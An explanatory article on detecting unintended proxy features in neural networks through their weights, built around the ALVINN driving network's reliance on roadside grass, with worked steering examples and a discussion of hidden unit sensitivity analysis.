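# Finding unintended proxy features by inspecting a neural network's learned weights

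## What is an unintended proxy feature, and where in a network would it show?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness of each pixel in a camera image into a steering angle, or a string of words into a guess at the next word. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the values of units in the previous layer, multiplies each value by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. A weight therefore determines how strongly one unit affects another, and in which direction. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A unit's activation is its value on a particular input, so activations change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

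Training sets a network's weights. A program repeatedly runs the network on many examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The designers choose the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but not the rule the network learns.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, in one unit or across several. The designers of a road-following network want it to use features such as the painted line. But if every road in the training images has grass beside it, the edge of the grass runs parallel to the line, and the network can also reduce its error by following the grass. Grass is then a proxy feature, which is a feature the network relies on because it accompanied the right answer in training, though the designers did not intend its use. The link between grass and steering angle in the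 training data is a spurious correlation, meaning that it may not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a rule that exploits such a link, so it scores well on familiar data but fails when the link breaks. Researchers were already looking for such cues around 1990 in the weights of ALVINN, a network that steered a van.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known medical case in which a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that appeared on it. By combining this with each hospital's overall rate of pneumonia, it could make reasonably good predictions while using very little information about the lungs.

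### Who decides what is unintended

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when two things vary together but changing one would not change the other. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term more loosely. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) defined the problem by causation. Papers more often called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (44%), because the cue was irrelevant to the task (36%), because its use was harmful (28%) or because a person doing the same task would not use it (18%). A paper could give more than one of these reasons.

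A correlation can be spurious in the statistician's sense and still be useful for prediction. In an example from Bell and Wang, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a program that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Whether a feature is unintended also depends on what the network is for. A company that builds a mower to follow the verge wants a network that tracks the edge of the grass, and a company that builds a car does not, but in principle the two networks could have identical weights. Inspection can therefore establish at most that a network relies on grass, and a person who knows the network's purpose has to judge whether that is a fault. Geirhos and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

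### Why a good test score can hide a proxy

The standard check on a trained network is a held-out test, in which the designers set aside some examples at random before training and score the network on them afterwards. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it's a poor way to catch a proxy, because a random split puts grassy roads in both the training and test examples.

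Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that people discard useful information when they shuffle their own data. The handwritten digits used to make MNIST, a standard set of test images, came from different writers working under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers, which discarded the information about which patterns hold from one writer to another.

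Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same placement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around, because it had learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the new images with the original placement, since the moons were smaller. Accuracy on such images therefore couldn't show whether a network used shape, position or pixel count.

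*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a network can come to rely on an unintended proxy. In the first, the proxy improves the score. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, and the ink may provide information that isn't in the picture of the lesion, so a network that ignored it would do worse on held-out images. In the second, which the paper calls underspecification, the proxy and the intended feature work equally well, and accidents of training determine which one the network uses. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The networks performed similarly on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which are evaluations built to probe one particular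 requirement. Finding nothing wrong in one network therefore doesn't show that another trained the same way is free of problems.

The problem persists in large models. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports tests of leading models on benchmarks of questions about images. On every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was higher than the additional accuracy it gained when given them. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the images, though the tests don't settle what models do when images are present.

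### Behaviour, activations and weights

A researcher who suspects a proxy can look for it in the network's behaviour, in its activations or in its weights.

Behavioural tests involve changing the input and observing the output. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They further trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on Wikipedia facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. A mid-sized version then completed 92% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern and 51% in a pattern from another subject area. Accuracy was still 90% when key words were replaced with their opposites, which should have destroyed the sentence's meaning. With random words in the pattern, accuracy fell to 22%, so the paper's most striking example, a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris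 clouded?", is less typical. The test works well, but someone had to think of checking sentence patterns first.

To inspect activations, researchers record the values of hidden units while the network runs. They usually then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the network has encoded the property, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations. But the network uses the property if changing it changes the output, and much of what a network encodes may never affect the output.

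In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured the difference between what a network encodes and what it uses. They trained probes on the last hidden layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They then deleted the combinations of activations, or directions, that a probe relied on, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Before deletion, a probe identified whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, so BERT clearly encoded this property. Deleting it left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Deleting the coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut that accuracy to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Good probe results alone would not have shown that deleting the two properties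 affects word prediction so differently.

An unchanged output doesn't prove that the information is unused either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another path. Elazar and colleagues intervened only on BERT's last hidden layer in this experiment, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, a possibility they go on to examine.

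Unlike its behaviour and activations, a network's weights are the same for every input, and they already determine what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. They are also more direct evidence of whether the network uses a feature, because a feature can affect the output only through them. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) applies this idea to a network that identifies the body part in a fetal ultrasound image. A probe could recover the scanner model from the activations with a score of 91, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But the weights that identified body parts barely aligned with the weights that identified scanners, which suggests that the network encoded the scanner but mostly did not use it. When the researchers planted a shortcut by choosing training images so that most pictures of each body part came from one scanner, the alignment rose and accuracy on the main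 task held steady. However, alignment is symmetrical, so it cannot show which task relies on the other's cue. Measuring it also requires scanner labels, so someone must already suspect that the scanner matters.

### A steering rule with two inputs

The smallest case is simple enough to work through by hand. Let *y* be the correct steering angle, with mean 0 and variance 1. The car's lane-line signal *L* is *y* plus noise of variance 1, because the paint is worn. Its grass signal *G* is *y* plus noise of variance 0.25, because the edge of the grass is crisp. The two noises are independent of each other and of *y*. The network is a single unit with two weights, *a* and *b*, and it steers by *aL* + *bG*.

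Training picks the *a* and *b* that make the average squared error smallest (the method of least squares). The error on any one occasion is (1 − *a* − *b*)*y*, minus *a* times the lane noise, minus *b* times the grass noise. Since the three parts are independent, their variances add:

mean squared error = (1 − *a* − *b*)² + *a*² + 0.25*b*²

At the minimum, the derivative of the error with respect to each weight is zero. This requires *a* = 1 − *a* − *b* for *a* and 0.25*b* = 1 − *a* − *b* for *b*. So *b* = 4*a*, which gives *a* = 1/6 and *b* = 2/3. The mean squared error is then 1/36 + 1/36 + 4/36 = 1/6.

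On a road with no grass, *G* is 0, so the rule steers by *L*/6. Its mean squared error is (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 26/36, or about 0.72. On average, it turns the wheel a sixth as far as the bend requires.

| Rule | Weight on lane line | Weight on grass | Error with grass | Error without grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on both signals | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Best rule using the lane line alone | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
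| Never steer | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a held-out test on grassy roads, the least-squares rule, which depends on grass, would have an error of 0.17, while the lane-line rule that the designers wanted would have an error of 0.50. The test would therefore miss the proxy and also rank the rule that uses it higher.

The example closely resembles one in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where one input causes the target and the other is a noisy effect of it. When the noise between cause and target has variance 10, least squares puts 1/11 of the weight on the cause and 10/11 on the effect. At variance 20, the weights are 1/21 and 20/21. More weight moves to the proxy (the effect) as the intended cue (the cause) gets noisier. Arjovsky and colleagues then imagine a setting that fixes the proxy at a million, where any rule with even a modest weight on it makes huge errors.

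Someone who read the steering weights before the car left grassy areas would see 2/3 beside "grass" and 1/6 beside "lane line", and could spot the problem. This works only because the inputs have names and comparable scales. If the grass sensor used units that made every reading a hundred times larger, least squares would give grass a weight of about 0.007, some 25 times smaller than the lane line's, and the car would steer exactly as before.

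Pixels are also identifiable, since each has a known place in the image, and they share a scale. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a small pattern to the top left corner of some MNIST images of a single digit and trained a small network on the result. They then mapped the largest weight leading out of each pixel. With no altered images, the corner of the map was blank, and it grew darker as the number of altered images rose from 10 to 100 to 2,000. In related tests that used a pattern of random noise over the image, one to three altered images among 60,000 measurably affected the network's answers. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary images but fell on images with the pattern. The result is encouraging for finding proxies by inspecting weights, though Yang and colleagues already knew which corner to check.

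### What hidden units change

That map covers only the weights that leave the input. Later weights come from hidden units, which have no names. A reader can interpret a weight of 2/3 from "grass" to the steering angle, but to interpret the same weight from hidden unit 212, someone must first work out what that unit responds to. It may respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues describe this as a common finding, which many researchers attribute to superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units.

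The other obstacle is that the effect of a weight depends on the other weights. If one hidden unit sits between the grass signal and the steering angle and passes its total on unchanged, weights of 2 going in and 1/3 coming out give the same 2/3 as before, as do weights of 200 and 1/300. If the outgoing weight is 0, the grass doesn't affect the steering, however large the incoming weight is. A second hidden unit can carry the same signal with the opposite sign and cancel the first. And where units replace negative totals with zero, a unit passes the grass signal on only when its other inputs leave its total above zero, so the same weight may affect the steering on only some roads.

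## What did the weights of the driving network ALVINN show?

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a program that steered a vehicle from camera images. Dean Pomerleau developed it as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University and tested it on the Navlab, a Chevrolet van with computer-controlled steering, and later on a sturdier vehicle, Navlab II. One of the networks he trained steered partly by the grass beside a highway. Pomerleau published a picture of that network's weights, and another from a network he had trained not to rely on the grass, so the case shows fairly directly how a proxy can appear in a network's weights.

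### The network and its training

In the doctoral thesis *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau settled on a network with only four hidden units. Each hidden unit receives all 960 pixels of a 30 by 32 camera image and feeds all 30 output units, which stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Each layer also receives one constant input, so the network has 961 × 4 + 5 × 30 = 3,994 weights (Waibel, *ALVINN*, lecture slides on the thesis). Pomerleau tried up to 70 hidden units and found that the extra ones mostly duplicated each other. With fewer than four, steering got worse, especially on highways, where the painted lines take up little of the image.

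Before an image reaches the network, a fixed formula turns the red, green and blue values of each pixel (*R*, *G* and *B*) into a single brightness:

*p* = *B*/255 + *B*/(*R* + *G* + *B*)

The formula favours blue because pavement has more blue than grass, dirt or yellow paint does. A grey road pixel with 150 of each colour scores 0.92, while a grass pixel with 60 red, 120 green and 40 blue scores 0.34. The program then sets the darkest 5% of pixels to −1 and the brightest 5% to 1, and spaces the rest in between. Grass therefore appears dark in the network's input, as does the yellow line along the left side of a highway.

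Training took about four minutes. While a person drove, the program made a new example every 2.5 seconds by pairing the current camera image with the driver's steering direction. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, so these examples don't show how to return there. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each image in 14 ways, as if the van had been somewhere else on the road, and calculated the steering direction that would correct each displacement. The original example and its 14 variants replaced older ones in a store of 200, and the program then adjusted the weights using the whole store.

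The shifted images introduced a new proxy. Shifting the view sideways leaves a strip along one edge that the camera never recorded. At first the program filled each missing pixel from the nearest visible point on the ground, which smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. The network then drove poorly on real camera images, which have no smears. Pomerleau changed the program to fill the strip by extending the lines parallel to the road. The average error on 100 test images fell from 3.5 to 2.2 output units, where one unit is one of the 30 steps between sharp left and sharp right. Pomerleau doesn't explain in the thesis how he noticed the smear.

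### Reading a weight diagram

Each weight diagram covers one hidden unit. A block of 30 by 32 squares, laid out like the camera image, shows the weight from each pixel to the unit. A strip of 30 squares shows the weight from the unit to each steering direction. White squares represent positive weights, black squares represent negative weights, and grey squares represent weights close to zero.

The unit's total is highest for an image that is bright where the block's weights are white and dark where they are black. The strip shows which steering directions the unit supports when its value is high. ALVINN's units can also take negative values, which reverse the strip's meaning, so a black square then shows support for its direction.

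The first published diagrams come from an earlier, larger network described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988). It had 29 hidden units and over 36,000 weights, and it took input from a laser range finder as well as the camera. It learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes instead of real driving.

When every road in those scenes had the same width, the hidden units became detectors for whole roads. One unit responded to a bright road slightly left or right of centre. Its strip had two matching groups of positive weights, one for a slight left turn and one for a slight right turn. Most other units in such networks also responded to roads in one to three positions.

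When road widths varied, the units detected single edges instead. One unit's weights changed abruptly along a diagonal on the left of the block, which matched the left edge of a road darker than its surroundings. Its strip supported a wide range of directions, which makes sense because a left edge in a given place could belong to a narrow or a wide road, which require different turns. The network would need other units that detect the right edge to decide between them.

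The design and training procedure were the same in both cases, and only the scenes differed. Pomerleau concluded that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". He meant this as an advantage over hand-written vision software, and it was, because half an hour of training produced a road follower about as good as one his colleagues had spent many months programming. But it also means that nothing in the procedure favours the edge of a road over any other stripe that happens to run alongside it.

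The weights from the range finder were fairly small, which suggests that the network made little use of it. The 1988 paper also reports a simple check of this, in which Pomerleau replaced the range finder's readings with a constant image of an obstacle-free scene and the van did not drive noticeably worse.

### A shortcut blocked in advance

The 1988 network had one more output, a unit that indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. Its value went back into the network as an input for the next image, which was meant to help the network find the road again.

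Pomerleau saw that this arrangement allowed a shortcut. A road that is lighter than its surroundings in one image is nearly always lighter in the next, so the network could get this output right by copying the input without using the image. It would then keep receiving and copying the same value, even if the road's brightness changed and made that value wrong.

To prevent this, Pomerleau gave the brightness input random values early in training, so copying it no longer helped and the network had to work out the relative brightness from the pixels. Once it could, he trained it with the correct value as input, which improved the steering. He arrived at this remedy by thinking about the design and the data, before there were any trained weights to inspect. He later removed the unit because the network could follow roads without it.

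### The grass in the corner

Highways required different features from single-lane roads. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) includes diagrams of the weights of a network with five hidden units at four points during its training on a two-lane highway. Diagonal black and white bands developed in the diagrams, and Pomerleau identified them as detectors for the yellow centre line and the white line at the road's right edge, which are the features a designer would want the network to use.

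A network trained on a four-lane divided highway turned out differently. The training stretch was at most two miles long and had grass on the left throughout, which appeared in the preprocessed image as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The further left the vehicle was in its lane, the larger the triangle became and the further right the vehicle needed to steer. The triangle's size was therefore a good guide to the steering direction, and the triangle was much bigger than any painted line. Other traffic hardly interfered, because a typical four-minute training run includes few if any passing cars (Pomerleau, 1992, *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*).

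The thesis shows the weights of all four hidden units in this network. In each unit, the weights from the upper corners of the image are fairly large, while the network largely ignores the centre and bottom. Pomerleau took this to mean that the network relied heavily on the grass at the upper left and on whatever had stayed constant at the upper right.

The effect appeared in a test on 180 highway images, 32 of which had a guardrail on the left. The network's average steering error on those 32 was more than double its average error on the whole set. Pomerleau judged that the network would have driven off the road and crashed on the stretch where those 32 images were taken.

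The preprocessing helps explain why a guardrail disrupted the network so much. The guardrail replaced the dark triangle of grass with a bright one, so pixels that had been near −1 were now near 1, and their contributions to a hidden unit all changed sign. With large weights on that corner, the unit's total would have moved far in the wrong direction.

On the road, the network drove for 4.0 miles before the safety driver had to take over. Pomerleau called even this distance somewhat lucky, because the stretch had no guardrails and little traffic. When other cars appeared, the vehicle often swerved slightly towards or away from them, depending on how bright they were against the background, as one would expect from a network with large weights at the edges of its view. The run ended at a bridge, where concrete barriers replaced the grass and the vehicle swerved sharply.

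The weights, the guardrail test and the bridge all support the same explanation. Pomerleau does not report the most direct test, setting the corner weights to zero and seeing how the steering changed. But he later trained a network that relied less on the corners, and it drove much better.

### Why random noise made it worse

Adding Gaussian noise, an independent random amount for every input, is a common way to stop a network from relying on accidents of its training data. Pomerleau cites work by Sietsma and Dow in which this cut a network's error rate at sorting waves by frequency from 17% to 0.5%. He retrained ALVINN on the same highway images with added noise, using standard deviations from 0.4 to 1.2 on pixel values that range from −1 to 1. All of these networks steered worse than the one trained without noise, and they did particularly badly on the guardrail images.

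Independent pixel noise averages out over a large area. If each pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over a patch of 100 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.08, while the average over four pixels has 0.4. The noise therefore hid the lane markings but left the patch of grass easy to see, and the networks came to depend even more on the grass, although it was the less reliable cue.

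### Noise in the shape of objects

In practice, whole objects that appear, vanish or change colour disturb a driving network. Pomerleau therefore wrote a program that added object-like shapes to the training images or recoloured shapes already there. He called this structured noise.

1. The program altered an image on three out of every four occasions that it came up in training. The remaining presentations were clean, so that the network still learned to handle ordinary views.
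2. It picked one starting pixel at random, with a preference for pixels near the upper corners, since things beside the road change more than the road does.
3. It checked whether that pixel already belonged to an object, by collecting all the connected pixels of similar brightness. If the resulting region was about the size of a plausible object, the program usually gave the whole region a new brightness. A dark patch of grass could turn bright this way, or blend into its surroundings.
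4. If there was no such object, it usually added one. It chose a hidden unit at random and grew a shape outwards from the starting pixel, using that unit's incoming weights as a guide.
5. It filled the new shape with a single random brightness.

The fourth step used the network's own weights. Call the starting pixel *s*, the chosen hidden unit *h*, and the weight from pixel *i* to that unit *w*(*i*, *h*). Pixel *i* joined the shape if

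*α* |*w*(*i*, *h*) − *w*(*s*, *h*)| + (1 − *α*) × (distance from *i* to *s*) < *T*

where *T* is a fixed threshold. (The thesis prints the inequality the other way round, but its explanation makes clear that a pixel over the threshold stays out.) With *α* at 0, only distance counts and the shape is a disc. With *α* at 1, the shape takes in every pixel in the image whose weight is close to that of the starting pixel. Pomerleau drew *α* at random between 0.1 and 0.3 for each image, which gave compact shapes that followed the bands in the weight diagram.

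Roadside objects and lane markings mostly point towards the vanishing point, as did the bands in the weights, so the shapes looked realistic without any calculation of camera angles. One of the printed examples looks much like a car passing on the right.

Shapes that follow the weights also disrupt the network most for their size. A shape that stays within one white or black band pushes the hidden unit's total in one direction, while a shape that crosses both adds to the total in one band and subtracts in the other, so much of its effect cancels. The noise therefore most disrupted whatever the hidden units relied on at that point in training, without anyone having to look at a diagram of the weights. Pomerleau did have to specify that the edges of the image are unreliable and what sizes objects were likely to be.

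He trained a new network with structured noise on the same sequence of images. In its weight diagram, the upper corners had faded, and the hidden units mainly detected the line along the left side of the lane. They gave little weight to the dashed line on the right, which was often missing or hidden behind other cars. The new network steered more accurately than the original over the whole test set, and its error on the guardrail images did not differ significantly from its overall error.

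It also drove much further on the same highway, making two runs of slightly over 10 miles and one of 21.2 miles, and passing the bridge that had stopped the earlier network. According to Pomerleau, the previous distance record for autonomous driving was 12 miles, set on a newly painted stretch of German autobahn closed to other traffic. During ALVINN's longest run, which averaged 45 miles an hour, 14 cars overtook it without disturbing its steering. The run ended when the width of the road changed significantly. Structured noise had dealt with objects at the roadside, but the network still depended on other things that had stayed constant in training.

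### Would more driving have removed the proxy?

Pomerleau argued that a simpler remedy, training on a longer stretch of road with some bridges in it, would probably not work. Grass is a good guide to steering over many miles of highway and is unreliable only in rare places such as bridges. Training minimises the total error over all the examples, so a network can do best overall by using the grass, even if that causes large errors on the few images where the grass is a poor guide. He also objected to longer training because he eventually wanted a kind of cruise control that a driver could train in minutes.

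The two-input steering rule from the previous section shows how strong this effect can be. There, the rule steered by *aL* + *bG*, with a worn lane line *L* and a crisp grass edge *G*, and training gave the grass a weight of 2/3. Suppose now that in a share *q* of the training images, something else stands where the grass should be, so that *G* is a random value with its usual variance of 1.25 but no relation to the correct angle. The mean squared error becomes

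(1 − *q*)[(1 − *a* − *b*)² + *a*² + 0.25*b*²] + *q*[(1 − *a*)² + *a*² + 1.25*b*²]

Setting the derivatives to zero gives *b* = 0.8(1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) and 2*a* = 1 − (1 − *q*)*b*. The solutions for a few values of *q* are:

| Share of images with misleading grass | Weight on lane line | Weight on grass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

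If one image in a hundred comes from a bridge, the weight on grass barely changes, however many miles of road the training covers. The weight falls substantially only when misleading images are common, and structured noise makes them common artificially. A real network is more flexible than this rule. With enough hidden units, it might learn to recognise a bridge and steer by the lines there, while still relying on grass everywhere else. It would then handle bridges but could fail at the next unfamiliar object.

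Pomerleau also considered other remedies. One was to train mainly on images where the network disagreed with the driver, or to penalise large errors more heavily, so that rare scenes would count for more. But drivers sometimes steer badly, and the network would then learn their mistakes. Neither method would teach it about a bridge that never appeared in training. Another option was to remove the connections from the corners of the image, but that requires someone to know exactly where the irrelevant features will appear, which depends on the camera and the road.

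### Did the weights give any warning?

The story of ALVINN and the bridge reached a wider audience long afterwards, through the journalist Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, 2016). The article opens in 1991 with Pomerleau in a Humvee that suddenly swerves as it approaches a bridge. He grabs the wheel just in time to avoid a crash. In the article, he later learns that the network had been using the grassy roadside as a guide by extensively testing its responses to "various visual stimuli" in the laboratory, and there is no mention of weight diagrams.

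The thesis agrees about the grass, the bridge and the human takeover, but it explains the failure mainly through the diagram and uses the guardrail images as evidence of the effect. Both accounts can be true, since the guardrail test is itself a test of responses to visual stimuli. The thesis also describes sensitivity analysis, which records how hidden units respond as the road moves around in the image, though its worked examples come from single-lane roads, not the highway network. The thesis is the better source for what the weights looked like, because it prints them and dates from within about a year of the events, while the article is a brief retelling 25 years later.

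Neither source shows that anyone noticed the problem in the weights before the failure. In the 2016 account, the vehicle swerved first and the investigation followed. The thesis describes the disturbed steering first and then uses the diagram to explain it, but it's organised as an argument and doesn't give the order in which Pomerleau worked. He may have looked at the corners of the diagram before the vehicle reached the bridge, but he left no record of doing so.

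Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes a network trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction of training, but in the other direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other. An analysis of the hidden units after this failure explained why. They detected the road itself weakly and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left.

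It's still plausible that a careful reader could have spotted the grass problem in time. The large corner weights were there as soon as training ended, and anyone who knew the camera's view could have worked out that the corners showed the roadside and not the lane. Pomerleau also knew that roadsides change. But the diagram shows only where in the image the network is sensitive. To predict trouble on bridges, a reader would also have to recognise what usually appears there and think of a place where it would be missing. Pomerleau made that connection in the thesis, when he already knew about the guardrail and bridge failures.

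## How far can a picture of a small network's weights be trusted?

In the highway network, the suspicious weights came from corners of the image where no part of the lane could appear, so they were fairly easy to interpret once Pomerleau knew about the guardrails. Many other weights are harder. In the thesis chapter on how the networks work, Pomerleau goes through several weight diagrams and points out what he could not explain.

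One hidden unit seemed to detect a road on the left of the image. Its positive weights there formed a trapezoid, the shape of a road in perspective, and it supported sharp left turns. But some weights in the middle of the trapezoid were negative, so the unit responded more to the road's borders than to its surface. It also had some positive weights on the right of the image and weakly supported a slight right turn. Pomerleau found that a road just right of centre also excited this unit a little. "Left-road detector" therefore describes most of what the unit does but leaves out a second, weaker role. In the two-road unit from the previous section, both roles were strong.

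The unit that detected the left edge of a road had large weights from the column of pixels at the far right of the image, nowhere near that edge. Pomerleau had no explanation for them, and he concluded that interpreting diagrams by eye can "only provide a gross explanation" of what a hidden unit does. These weights matter to anyone looking for proxies, since large weights at the side of the image were also the sign of the grass problem. The diagram doesn't show whether they reveal a cue that nobody had thought of or hardly affect the steering.

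ALVINN was also a favourable case for this kind of inspection because its inputs are pixels, so the weights into a hidden unit form a picture that a person can compare with a road. Even so, the weights of the unit that Pomerleau presents as more typical are clearly structured but have no obvious role in following a road.

### Incoming and outgoing weights

The neuroscientists Lehky and Sejnowski had run into a related problem a few years earlier. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) describes a network that works out how a surface curves from the way light falls on it, and a longer account, *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987), gives the details. They trained the network, which had 27 hidden units, on 2,000 images of curved surfaces. After about 40,000 presentations, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct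 values.

The training images contained no sharp edges, so the network could only have been using the shading. But the incoming weights of most hidden units formed light and dark bands at various angles, similar to the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Neuroscientists had generally assumed that those cells detect edges or bars, and someone who saw only the incoming weights would probably have assumed the same about the hidden units.

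The outgoing weights showed what the units did. Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's outgoing connections its "projective field", by analogy with the receptive field, the pattern of input that drives the unit. Some units mainly affected the outputs for the direction in which the surface curves most, and others affected the outputs that distinguish bulges from hollows. A few seemed to provide information about the ratio between the surface's largest and smallest curvatures. The same three types appeared in many training runs that started from different random weights, which makes this interpretation more credible. However, Sejnowski and Lehky warned that some units had irregular weights, and that units might work in combinations that nobody would notice by examining them one at a time.

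ALVINN's diagrams show both the incoming and the outgoing weights, so Pomerleau already had the information that Lehky and Sejnowski recommended using, and he still could not explain some units. He thought their approach was on the right track, but that a person's impression of the two sets of weights could not replace a measurement.

### Measuring what a hidden unit contributes

Pomerleau called his method hidden unit sensitivity analysis. He and David Touretzky also presented it in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (1993). It extends a standard neuroscience experiment, in which researchers show an animal many patterns and record which ones make a neuron respond. In a network with one hidden layer, researchers can also calculate how much a hidden unit's response affects the output.

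The first step is to give the network images of a road in many positions and orientations and record the hidden unit's activation on each one. ALVINN's activations range from −1 to 1. The second step is to find the correct output unit for each image, meaning the one of the 30 that stands for the steering direction the road requires, and look up the hidden unit's weight to it. Multiplying the two numbers gives the hidden unit's contribution:

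contribution of unit *h* on image *x* = *a*(*h*, *x*) × *w*(*h*, *c*(*x*))

Here *a* is the activation, *w* is the outgoing weight and *c*(*x*) is the correct output unit for image *x*. Pomerleau plotted each hidden unit's contribution as a surface above a grid of road positions and orientations. The surfaces for all the hidden units add up to the total input to the correct output unit, and a fixed S-shaped function turns this total into that unit's activation.

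Pomerleau compares the multiplication to Gorman and Sejnowski's 1988 analysis of a network that classified sonar echoes. They multiplied inputs by weights to see what drove each hidden unit, whereas Pomerleau multiplied hidden activations by outgoing weights to see how each unit affected the correct answer.

He applied the method to the typical unit whose role was unclear. The unit helped the network turn left when the road was on the left, as its weights suggested. It also helped on straight roads, which was less obvious. On those roads, its activation and its weights to the straight-ahead outputs were both negative, so their product was positive. The unit made a significant positive contribution on a large share of possible roads and almost never a harmful one.

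### Units that suppress wrong answers

Pomerleau then analysed all four hidden units of a network trained on a single-lane road. Units 1 and 3 alone activated the correct output. Units 2 and 4 suppressed it on almost every road, so they seemed to make the network worse.

He doubted this because training included weight decay, which shrinks weights that do nothing to reduce the error, so the outgoing weights of useless units would have ended up near zero. Recording when unit 2 was active didn't help much either, since the unit responded to a wide range of roads.

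The explanation was that the network must also turn off the wrong outputs. Pomerleau repeated the analysis for an incorrect output 15 places from the correct one and found that units 2 and 4 were crucial for suppressing it, particularly on roads that required a shallow turn. The incorrect output stayed close to −1 on every road he tried.

A calculation for a single image, with invented numbers, shows how this can work:

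| Hidden unit | Activation | Weight to correct output | Contribution | Weight to wrong output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.24 | −1.5 | −1.20 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.70 | 0.2 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.12 | −1.4 | −0.84 |
| Total | | | 1.42 | | −2.09 |

If the S-shaped function is the hyperbolic tangent, the correct output is 0.89 and the wrong one is −0.97. Removing units 2 and 4 raises the correct output slightly, to 0.94, but also raises the wrong output to −0.05. A researcher who measured only the correct output would conclude that the network works better without them, although the gap between the two outputs has nearly halved.

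Someone looking for proxies could make the same mistake with a suspicious cue. A unit that responds to grass might not help select the correct direction but could still affect the steering by ruling out others.

### Networks that had never seen a turn

Pomerleau also tested the method on two networks with known faults. He trained one on a stretch of single-lane road with straight sections and right turns but no left turns, and the other on a stretch with no turns. In both cases he left out the shifted and rotated images that normally added variety to the training.

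He judged that it would be hard to tell from either weight diagram that anything was wrong. The surface for the correct output made both faults clear. The first network strongly suppressed the correct output on roads that required a left turn, and the second could not respond correctly to roads that required a sharp turn in either direction.

These faults can be harder to see in a diagram than the grass problem. A network that relies on grass needs weights from the pixels where the grass appears, and if those pixels are far from the lane, large weights there look out of place. A network that has never learned to turn left doesn't need any unusual weights. The failure can come from ordinary-looking negative weights to the left-turn outputs, and healthy networks have many negative weights too, as units 2 and 4 show. To notice the missing skill, a reader would have to work out what the weights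 do together on a left-hand bend, which is what sensitivity analysis calculates.

However, the surface that exposed the faults plotted the network's output. Anyone could have produced it without inspecting the hidden units, by feeding in roads at every position and orientation and recording the answers. The surfaces for individual units help explain failures, but in these two cases a systematic test of behaviour was enough to find them.

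Sensitivity analysis covers only the properties that the researcher thinks to vary. If Pomerleau had shifted and rotated the view in images of the grassy highway, the grass would have moved with the lane and the network would have steered correctly, so the test would have shown no problem. He would have had to vary the grass separately from the road, as the guardrail images happened to do. Sensitivity analysis could therefore have missed the proxy, which was fairly easy to see in the weight diagram, although the diagrams did not reveal the absent turns.

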